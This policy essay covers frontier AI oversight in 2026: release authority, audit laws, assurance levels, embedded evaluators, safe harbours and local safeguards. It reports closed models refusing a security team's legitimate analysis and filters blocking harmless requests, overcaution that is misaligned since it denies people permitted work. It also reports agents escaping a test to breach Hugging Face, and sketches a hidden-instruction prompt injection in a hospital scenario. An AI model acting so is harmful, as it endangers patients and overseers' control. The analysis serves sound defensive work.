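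Anthropic might also have wanted a more predictable government. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March. Amodei proposed limiting the blocking power to four risks and adding protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A legal process with clear limits could make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, even while giving the state a new power, provided that the law also restricted the powers officials already had. Other developers would benefit too, which may help explain why the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Hassabis's plan within a day, according to TechCentral.

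OpenAI was less willing to give up the final decision on release. In June, it proposed that CAISI should have to test frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a model under this plan, and that a developer could release one if CAISI missed its deadline. A developer could want these limits without wanting weaker safety, because an understaffed agency with a veto could hold up harmless models for months. But the deadline would also let a dangerous model through whenever the agency fell behind.

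OpenAI's choice of agency may also matter. Lawfare agrees that CAISI has the core expertise, but notes that it is part of the Commerce Department, which traditionally promotes industry's interests. Lawfare adds that any supervisor will follow the party in power unless agencies become truly independent.

### Three designs compared

Hassabis, Amodei and the White House offered three different answers in 2026 to the question of who should have authority over frontier models.

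| | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's federal system | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the test | The body, at first in consultation with developers | Government standards, for four risks | Each company; signatories meet to agree standards |
| Runs it | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | A government agency, or private bodies it authorises | The company, then an outside auditor or evaluator |
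| Sees the results | The body and the developer | The tester and the government | A committee of the company's board |
| Can block a release | Nobody at first; later, a model would have to pass to enter the US market | The government | The company |

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of the funding so that the body could afford top researchers and large amounts of computing power. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, would also supervise the new body.

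Industry funding is the obvious weakness. Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* reports that member firms paid $958.8 million of FINRA's $1.62 billion operating revenue in 2024. It also cites the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found sanctions against only 18 investment bankers, none for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. Tuch judged that the system had failed, though so few cases could also mean that bankers behaved well.

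The Gujarat experiment suggests that industry-funded tests can still be reliable if the money goes through a central pool and companies can't choose their own testers. According to TechCentral, Hassabis's body would have both features, along with a mostly independent board. But hundreds of factories needed audits in Gujarat, whereas the AI body would depend on a few large contributors. If one of them threatened to leave while the scheme was still voluntary, the body would risk losing much of its income and one of the main companies it was meant to check. Developers would also help write the first tests. Hassabis wants the body to create its own secret tests eventually, but sets no date.

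He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. A single company would find it hard to slow down while its competitors carried on, so coordination could improve safety. But a slowdown could also protect the leading companies' existing products from better ones, so people with no stake in those products would need to decide when it starts and ends.

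Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, welcomed the plan but wants testing to be compulsory, transparent and independent. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, he argues that government and large companies shouldn't make these decisions alone, especially because the US government was considering buying stakes in AI companies. If it did, even a government agency would have a financial interest in the models it tested.

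The main difference between Amodei's plan and Hassabis's is that Amodei's would let the government block or reverse a release from the start. Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews and make them compulsory once they had proved reliable, so companies under his plan would keep the final decision on releases for an unspecified time. Under Amodei's plan, private testers could still examine the models to government standards, much as private bodies check radio devices.

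Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord of 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and to stop them hacking other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would each check that these controls worked. A board committee would receive the reports and make sure that any problems were fixed.

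Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. It resembles Gujarat's old audit system more than the reformed one, because each company can pick its own auditor. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes text saying it "may make sense to codify" the steps in law later. Until then, an auditor who finds a serious fault can report it to the board but can't make the company act.

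A September 2026 paper from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington, warns about capture and regulatory moats in proposals of this kind. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the paper also observes that the industry's plans mostly address catastrophic risks, which may leave out harms to civil rights and liberties. Bogen, who co-wrote the paper and used to lead work on responsible AI at Meta, argues that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour unless other measures back them up.

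The CDT's point about scope applies to all three designs. A company might prefer narrow rules because catastrophic-risk tests affect an occasional launch, while rules on discrimination or privacy could affect its products every day. But the case for central testing is also strongest for catastrophic risks, so a narrow proposal doesn't reveal the company's motive. The proposal is more suspicious if the company also opposes separate rules for everyday harms. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) accepts that special rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but calls for an expert agency that would also protect competition and personal data.

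### Which preferences became rules

The companies mostly want a mix of state and company control. They accept, and sometimes request, public standards and outside testing. They disagree about the power to stop a release. Amodei would give it to the government immediately, Hassabis would introduce it later, and OpenAI's June plan would not give it to the tester.

The measures in effect or passed into law by early December 2026 were mostly the less restrictive ones. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass transparency laws in California and New York, and SB 315 in Illinois, whose audit requirement starts in 2028. Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the voluntary June order. All three also signed the accord. Congress had not created Hassabis's proposed standards body or the blocking power Amodei proposed. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed compulsory testing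 and a FINRA-style body among ideas under discussion.

This pattern fits the theory that companies get the rules they want, but the White House had its own objections to stronger rules. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that there would be no equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI. In October, CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that Trump had praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic asked for a federal power to block models and didn't get it. Neither the administration nor the leading companies strongly opposed the measures that succeeded, so we can't tell from the outcome whose preference decided it.

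Company control under the accord is also less secure than it looks, because the government kept the export-control powers it had used against Fable 5. The R Street Institute, a think tank quoted by TechCentral, called these powers "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company that became inconvenient.

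## Independent audits and open scrutiny

If officials and companies want control for its own sake, we would expect them to neglect measures that let outsiders check AI systems. They would have less to fear from independent audits, which admit only a chosen firm, than from open auditing, which lets anyone look for faults and publish what they find. Illinois made independent audits compulsory in 2026, and California and Congress took up similar ideas. The spread of these audits seems to contradict the prediction, but it doesn't tell us much about open auditing.

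### How a frontier audit works

Financial auditors read records that the public never sees and publish an opinion that investors can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with the relevant standards. They would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

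An audit would go roughly as follows:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on the scope, the access and the level of assurance.
2. The developer opens its systems, records and staff to the auditor in a secure setting. The setting should also stop the developer from watching the tests, since it could use what it saw to prepare for the next audit.
3. The auditor repeats some of the developer's own tests, runs new ones, and compares what staff say with the written records.
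4. The developer can correct factual errors but can't change the conclusions.
5. The board, and sometimes a regulator, receives the full report. The public gets a summary or a redacted version.
6. The auditor states the conditions under which the findings hold, and the findings lapse when those conditions change.

The last step matters because AI products change often. Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot can't do much to help a hacker, and a month later the company gives the chatbot a tool for running code. The model's weights are the same, but the finding may no longer be true.

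Brundage and colleagues also warn about *abstraction errors*, where an auditor checks one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, the company's main product may have good safeguards while a riskier internal model has weak ones. The public service may also be secure while the weights sit on a poorly protected server, where a thief could take them and run the model without safeguards. Like Scott's foresters, auditors tend to make this mistake because some things are easier to examine than others. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the company and not just its best-known model.

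### What each level of assurance allows an auditor to conclude

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how far a reader can rely on an audit, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; deliberate concealment |
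| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | The auditor got the same results as the company's own tests, and the company followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run has exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
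| AAL-4 | Continuous; checks on the hardware and surprise inspections | The company is complying, even if it has been trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 fairly soon for the leading ones. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 if people invested heavily in it, and AAL-4 late that year. The audits that lawmakers required in 2026 could therefore catch carelessness but probably not determined fraud.

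Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels might cost several million dollars a year. The Illinois law covers only frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million audit would cost them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Even if the cost were several times higher, money would be a poor reason for such a company to resist. The staff time an audit takes or the risk of a leak might be better reasons.

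Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from a larger market for audits. They also have more experience of this work than almost anyone else, and some of their recommendations would make the auditor's business harder. At AAL-3, for instance, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. At AAL-4, the most thorough level, they think governments would probably have to take part because the auditors would need legitimacy, enforcement powers and national security information, so the audit would not be wholly independent of the state.

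### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models remotely, before release. They learn little from these tests about how a company uses its models internally. Internal use can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to download.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that some evaluators should work inside the developer's offices, with access similar to that of employees doing the same kind of safety work. Working on site makes it easier to follow up unexpected findings. It can also be more secure than remote access, because sensitive material doesn't have to leave the building.

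Two such assessments had taken place by September. In March, one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

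The first assessment shows that an outsider can find real faults quickly. The second shows that a company can concede little and still say it has been independently investigated, although OpenAI did at least give outsiders access soon after an embarrassing failure.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a much more demanding arrangement. Evaluators would continuously examine how the company monitors its agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models behave deceptively. They would get any further information they requested unless the company had a specific reason to refuse. They would publish a detailed report at least every three months, and the company could redact sensitive passages but not ones it merely disliked. Serious concerns the company failed to address would go to its board, and then to a government body if nothing else had worked.

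Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed, though no law required either of them to. A company that only wanted to keep outsiders away wouldn't have volunteered, but one that expected outsiders to come anyway might prefer to choose them. Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site inspection is already common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Inspectors in those industries have legal authority, whereas embedded AI evaluators are there at the company's invitation. If a company withdrew that invitation after a bad report, it would be breaking a promise but probably not a law.

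### Who hires the auditor in the new laws

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

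The developer hires the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) describes rules against other financial ties between them and against making the payment depend on the result. But the developer hires an auditor every year, so it can still reward a good report by keeping the same firm instead of choosing another. The factories in Gujarat had much the same power over their auditors before the reform.

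The Illinois auditor also mainly checks whether a developer is doing what it said it would. The law makes each developer write and follow its own safety framework, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can fail to meet. The X Radio reported that lawmakers clarified the auditor's qualifications and what the audit covers after hearing concerns from Anthropic and others, including the campaign group Secure AI. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

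The Illinois law that lets private firms carry out inspections also centralises AI rule-making. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law reserves AI regulation to the state and overrides local rules.

California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026. SB 813 sets standards for *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

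Random Lengths News reports that under recommendations California Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November, the state would set minimum standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. The state would also be able to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. The report doesn't mention who would choose, pay or dismiss the testers.

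The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would create two checks at the national level. Large developers would have to hire an auditor each year, under payment rules like those in Illinois, to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The largest would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks were good enough. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that about five companies fall in this group.

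A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. Once retained, a verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't soften the report first. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model.

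| Measure | Who approves the auditor | Who chooses and pays | Who can dismiss the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No licence; the law sets qualifications | The developer | The developer, by hiring another firm the next year |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state sets standards and keeps a register | The developer, by contract | The developer, by not inviting the evaluator back |
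| California's November recommendations | The state would set the standards for testing | Undecided | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | No licence; the bill requires competence | The developer | The developer, by hiring another firm the next year |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The Under Secretary | The developer chooses; the bill has no rule on fees | The Under Secretary can revoke the licence; nothing stops the developer from changing verifier |

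The federal bill would also stop states from imposing new audit duties on frontier developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors. The summary names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was still in committee and that the other sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November.

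The bill could also pass but achieve little. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises how little the bill does to set up the office that would license the verifiers. An office without enough experts would have to take an applicant's plan largely on trust.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that AI companies pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. If each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the leading ones would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million each. Even $10 million would cover up to ten AAL-2 audits, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate.

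An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period. This resembles the reformed audit system in Gujarat. The arrangement would centralise the choice of auditor to make the testing more independent, but whoever controlled the fund would become worth lobbying. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the first money, so the companies might have some influence over the fund from the beginning.

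Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding. This is some evidence that Anthropic does not have a strong wish for control, although endorsing a fund costs it nothing until the fund exists. Neither the Illinois law nor the federal bill includes such a fund. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in 2026 with a less ambitious request. They asked companies to admit several groups of evaluators, give them the same access as the company's own safety staff, and let them decide what to publish.

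### An audit law that few employers seem to follow

New York City has required AI audits for longer than any of these places. Under its Local Law 144, an employer can't use an automated tool to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

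In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants, searching as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, less than 5% in each case.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools at all. The law also applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does, without having to publish or explain that decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

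The Office of the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city department responsible for enforcing the law relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

This is fire-alarm oversight, which relies on affected people to complain, but hardly anyone is in a position to do so. A rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved, let alone that its audit is missing. The city's failure probably came from an easily avoided definition and a lack of technical staff rather than from officials protecting their own power, since they gained nothing obvious from leaving the law unused. Counting laws would still make New York look like a success for independent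 auditing.

Illinois should find it easier to know who has to comply. Its law applies to a few very large developers, identified by computing power and revenue, rather than to thousands of employers who decide for themselves whether they are covered. The state may still have trouble judging the quality of the audits. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed only because the law requires it are more likely to do the minimum. If the attorney general's office can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, developers have little reason to pay for thoroughness.

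### Scrutiny open to anyone

A researcher needs only an ordinary account to test a public model, but doing so can be risky. Many companies' terms of service forbid users from bypassing safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to try. The company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for this research. The second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher's activity looks much like an attacker's in the company's logs. The paper suggests that a trusted outside body, such as a university, could vouch for researchers in advance,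 or that the company could run a fair appeals process for people it had suspended.

Some companies already had programmes that gave selected researchers special access. Longpre and colleagues objected that the company decides who gets access, so it can favour people who are unlikely to embarrass it. Under their proposal, companies could still ban real attackers but would lose some of their control over which researchers get access.

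Protection is of limited use if nobody receives the results. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a system for reporting flaws, based largely on long-established practice in software security. For example, a teacher might discover that an odd sequence of words makes a chatbot reveal private information.

1. Maya fills in a standard form describing the flaw, the model's version and how to reproduce the problem.
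2. The developer has a public programme that accepts reports about safety as well as security, and promises not to punish her for the testing.
3. A coordination centre passes the report to other developers, because the same words may work on their models too.
4. The developers get some time to fix the flaw before Maya publishes it.

The third step is the largest change from existing practice. Without it, Maya would have to guess which models have the flaw and find out where each company wants its reports sent. A centre of this kind would be a central body holding a lot of dangerous information, but it would pass on other people's discoveries and wouldn't decide who was allowed to look for flaws.

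Companies and governments have adopted independent scrutiny only in part. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions and to whom the company has given access under its own criteria. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting schemes for other companies, published a standard promise of legal protection for AI researchers that companies can choose to adopt. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders to find ways round their safeguards, though often only people they had invited or approved.

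American law has changed less. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption that would have protected researchers who bypass technical barriers to study AI models for bias and other harms. It reasoned that the researchers' main problem was the companies' terms and account bans, which a copyright exemption wouldn't fix. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending safe harbours, conditional on following good practice.

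The FRONTIER Act would make licensed verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, but it offers no comparable protection to uninvited researchers. Members of the public could confidentially report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary, who would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident covers things like stolen weights and loss of control, so many of the flaws that outside researchers find wouldn't count.

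There are innocent explanations for part of this difference. A public channel could attract thousands of useless reports, some of which a small office would have to ignore. A verifier with access to secrets also faces greater legal risk than someone with an ordinary account. But these reasons don't explain why there is no safe harbour at all, since one would require very little of the government and wouldn't force companies to reveal anything.

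### Would competing verifiers cut corners?

Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that governments lack the technical knowledge to keep up with AI, while the companies that have it have no democratic right to decide which risks the public should bear. They therefore propose that the government set the outcomes it wants and license several competing private verifiers to design and run the tests. The government could take away a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete or its independence was compromised.

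Supporters expect private verification to adapt faster than a regulator could. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) called private verifiers "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" when explaining an earlier draft of the federal bill. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes that the bill doesn't fix detailed technical standards in law. Fathom, the non-profit that Freedman runs, has campaigned for the idea, and Hadfield was one of the experts who advised California on its November recommendations.

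Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks competition will discourage thorough audits. Developers will pay the verifiers and will want quick, cheap approval, so a verifier that does more than the minimum will lose business. Scholl's example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They had government approval, and the banks paid them to rate packages of loans. An agency that refused to give a package the top rating could expect the bank to go to a competitor. The penalties for bad ratings came years later, if at all, and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

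Suppose, using invented figures, that a strict verifier would lose a client worth $10 million a year, while a lenient one would keep the client but risk losing a licence worth $100 million in future fees. If the chance of exposure is 2% a year, leniency has an expected cost of $2 million a year, so it is more profitable than losing the client. Strictness is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 10% a year. With about five companies in the market, one client could easily provide a fifth of a verifier's income, which adds to the pressure to be lenient.

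The FRONTIER Act contains a partial answer. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to control catastrophic risk adequately. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to record problems in writing. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings. This would serve some of the same purpose as the repeat readings in Gujarat, though those were routine and these assessments would be at the Under Secretary's discretion.

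The bill's immunity rule strengthens Scholl's objection. If lawsuits are nearly impossible, a lenient verifier mainly has to fear losing its licence. When the risk is a rare catastrophe, the verifier may lose its licence only after the damage, or never, because a dangerous model can go for years without causing a disaster.

Scholl considers assigning verifiers at random, which would end the shopping around. He objects that it would also end the competition meant to improve the tests. But verifiers could still compete for a larger share of the assignments by being more accurate. The harder problem is how to score their accuracy, since catastrophic risk can't be measured directly as pollution can. A government might have to rely on substitutes, such as whether others can reproduce a verifier's results or how many planted faults it finds.

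Scholl is right about systems in which developers choose among competing verifiers. His argument is weaker against private verification in general, because it depends on developers being able to switch verifiers. It also doesn't show that a government tester would do better, since a tester that needs developers' permission also has a reason not to upset them.

### Do the new audits count against the claim?

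Two legislative choices count against the simplest version of the claim, which is that a wish for control always leads officials to keep safety testing in government hands. Illinois lawmakers could have asked for a state testing office, but they gave the inspections to private auditors. The sponsors of the federal bill made a similar choice for the most dangerous models, where the case for state testing is strongest.

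But it matters who selects the outsiders. In Illinois and under the White House Accord, the developer does. Under the federal bill, the state would decide who was eligible and the developer would choose from that list. Of the four powers, both designs give outsiders the power to run the test but not the power to act on the results. People selected by neither the developer nor the state have received very little. This evidence fits the claim better, because a central body that disliked losing control would tolerate selected auditors and neglect uninvited researchers, which is roughly what has happened.

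Secrecy explains part of this pattern, since someone has to choose who sees a company's weights and internal records. But secrecy doesn't justify letting the developer make that choice, and it has no bearing on protections for researchers who test models already on sale. Habit may explain the rest, because companies normally hire their own financial auditors and legislators may have copied that arrangement without thinking about control. Independent researchers also have no lobby comparable to the developers', so lawmakers may not have heard much from them.

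Pooled funding could help show whether developers resist independent audits because of cost, secrecy or loss of control. A large developer would pay little, share its secrets with a small group of vetted people, and lose only its choice of auditor. California has not yet decided how its proposed testing would work. If companies there accept audits by firms they hire but oppose the same audits by firms a fund assigns, neither cost nor secrecy will explain the difference.

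## Safeguards run by users, organisations and local governments

Local safeguards can be technical or political. The technical ones include filters, limits on what a model can access, and defences in institutions that someone might use AI to attack. A hospital, for example, can filter what its AI system tells staff. The political ones are city and state rules, including rules for AI companies that do business there. A central body that valued control for its own sake would probably dislike both kinds, because it can't easily direct thousands of separate decisions. The US government has fought state AI laws since December 2025, which fits this prediction, but China's far more centralised government has encouraged companies to release open-weight models.

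Individuals can use some technical safeguards on their own, such as Glaze, a tool that helps artists protect their work from AI training. In *Dual Governance*, Ghosh and Lakshmi (2023) favour such tools because people can use them while governments debate a law. But nobody oversees the tools' quality or can make companies respect them, so Ghosh and Lakshmi want federal agencies to set standards and the public to supply tools and audits.

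### A hospital's own model

Imagine a hospital that wants an AI system to draft letters and answer staff's questions about medicines. It chooses an open-weight model and sets it up in four steps:

1. *Installation.* Technicians copy the weights onto the hospital's own servers. Patients' records stay in the building, and the developer can't see the requests, change the model or cut off the service.
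2. *Filtering.* A second, smaller model called a *classifier* reads every request and every answer and blocks the ones it judges unsafe, such as a dose far above the usual limit.
3. *Access limits.* The main model can read the file of the patient whom the doctor is treating. It can't open other files, write prescriptions or send anything outside the hospital.
4. *Human checks.* A pharmacist approves any advice that would change a prescription.

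The hospital's filter will miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones. If staff make 10,000 requests a day and 20 would lead to a dangerous answer, a filter that catches 95% of those stops 19 and misses one. If it also blocks 1% of the harmless requests, it wrongly stops about 100 a day. More than four-fifths of the blocked requests are then harmless, and irritated staff may turn to a chatbot on their own phones, where the hospital has no filter.

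The hospital receives a referral letter with a hidden instruction in tiny white text, telling the model to collect patients' addresses and send them to a stranger. The technicians tuned the filter to catch medical errors, so it misses the instruction. The model tries to follow it but can't open the other files or send a message. Six months later, without repeating the tests, the hospital connects the model to its appointment system, which can do both. When another such letter arrives, the model collects the addresses and sends them to the stranger.

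The hospital could have prevented that failure because it controlled the filter, the connections and the tests. It doesn't control these for anyone else who downloads the same weights. The filter is a separate program on the hospital's servers, so other users don't get it with the model. Refusal training comes with the weights, but users can undo it. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get round the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai.

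| Threat | The hospital's filter | Its access limits | Its other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model suggests a dangerous dose to a nurse | Usually stops it | No effect | The pharmacist may notice |
| A letter contains a hidden instruction | May miss it | Stop it until someone loosens them | Logs help to trace the damage |
| A criminal uses another copy to write convincing emails to staff | No effect | No effect | Email scanning and two-step logins may stop the attack |
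| A criminal uses another copy to attack a different hospital | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Someone uses another copy to help make a pathogen | No effect | No effect | Infection control may limit the harm |

There are no adequate figures on how many deployers run their own safeguards. Developers of open-weight models can't see how people run their copies, and public download sites give only some idea of how far a model has spread. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that developers have posted more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Some of those versions may be safer than the original and others less so. A useful survey would have to ask deployers whether their filter was switched on and when they last tested it, since a hospital, for example, can have a filter and not use it.

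### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think society should rely mainly on defences outside the model. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a model often lacks the information needed to identify a harmful request. The same persuasive email to a company's employees could be marketing or *phishing*, an attempt to trick people into giving up passwords. An email scanner has more information than the model, including who sent the message, how many people received it and where its links lead.

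They call this approach *resilience* and prefer it to *non-proliferation*, which means keeping powerful models in a few hands. Non-proliferation gets harder to enforce as the cost of building a given model falls. It also creates single points of failure, because a flaw in one of the few permitted models would affect everyone who relied on it. Resilience includes better defences for likely targets, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting so that others can learn from what went wrong. Most of these measures would be useful even if AI turned out to be less dangerous than people fear.

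Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reaches a similar position from a stronger distrust of central power. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes speeding up the development of technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't require an authority to decide who the good people are. For example, better ventilation and filters protect the people in a building from both natural and engineered viruses, and the owner can install them without knowing who might attack.

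But Buterin, a committed opponent of central power, doesn't rely on decentralised defence alone. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested legal liability for harm and, if that proved too weak, a central mechanism for cutting the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need regular approval from several international bodies to keep running.

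An attack in July 2026 shows how restrictions can hurt defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its security team asked several closed models to help analyse the attack, and they refused. *Open-source AI fuels global tech ecosystem* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the team then investigated by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model's safety settings were adjustable, so the team could allow work that a closed model misclassified as an attack. Cheng's article appeared in Chinese state media, which has an interest in praising a Chinese model, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. The incident still illustrates why someone might want to control a filter locally. GLM-5.2 was also the model that the hackers had been discussing a few weeks earlier.

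### When one unprotected copy is enough

The most serious reply to Narayanan, Kapoor and Buterin is that one unprotected copy may be enough to cause some harms. If 999 of 1,000 users keep their safeguards, the remaining user can still use the model to help start an epidemic, and nobody can recall or repair that copy. The other 999 filters protect people from bad medical advice but would not protect them from the epidemic.

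Arithmetic makes clear which harms the reply applies to. If each attack succeeds with probability p and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If defences stop 99% of attacks and criminals make 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%. If each success is a $10,000 fraud, the expected loss is $10,000, compared with $1 million without defences, and most people would call that a good result. If one success means an epidemic, a 63% chance is terrible. Restricting access could help by reducing the number of attempts. With five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%.

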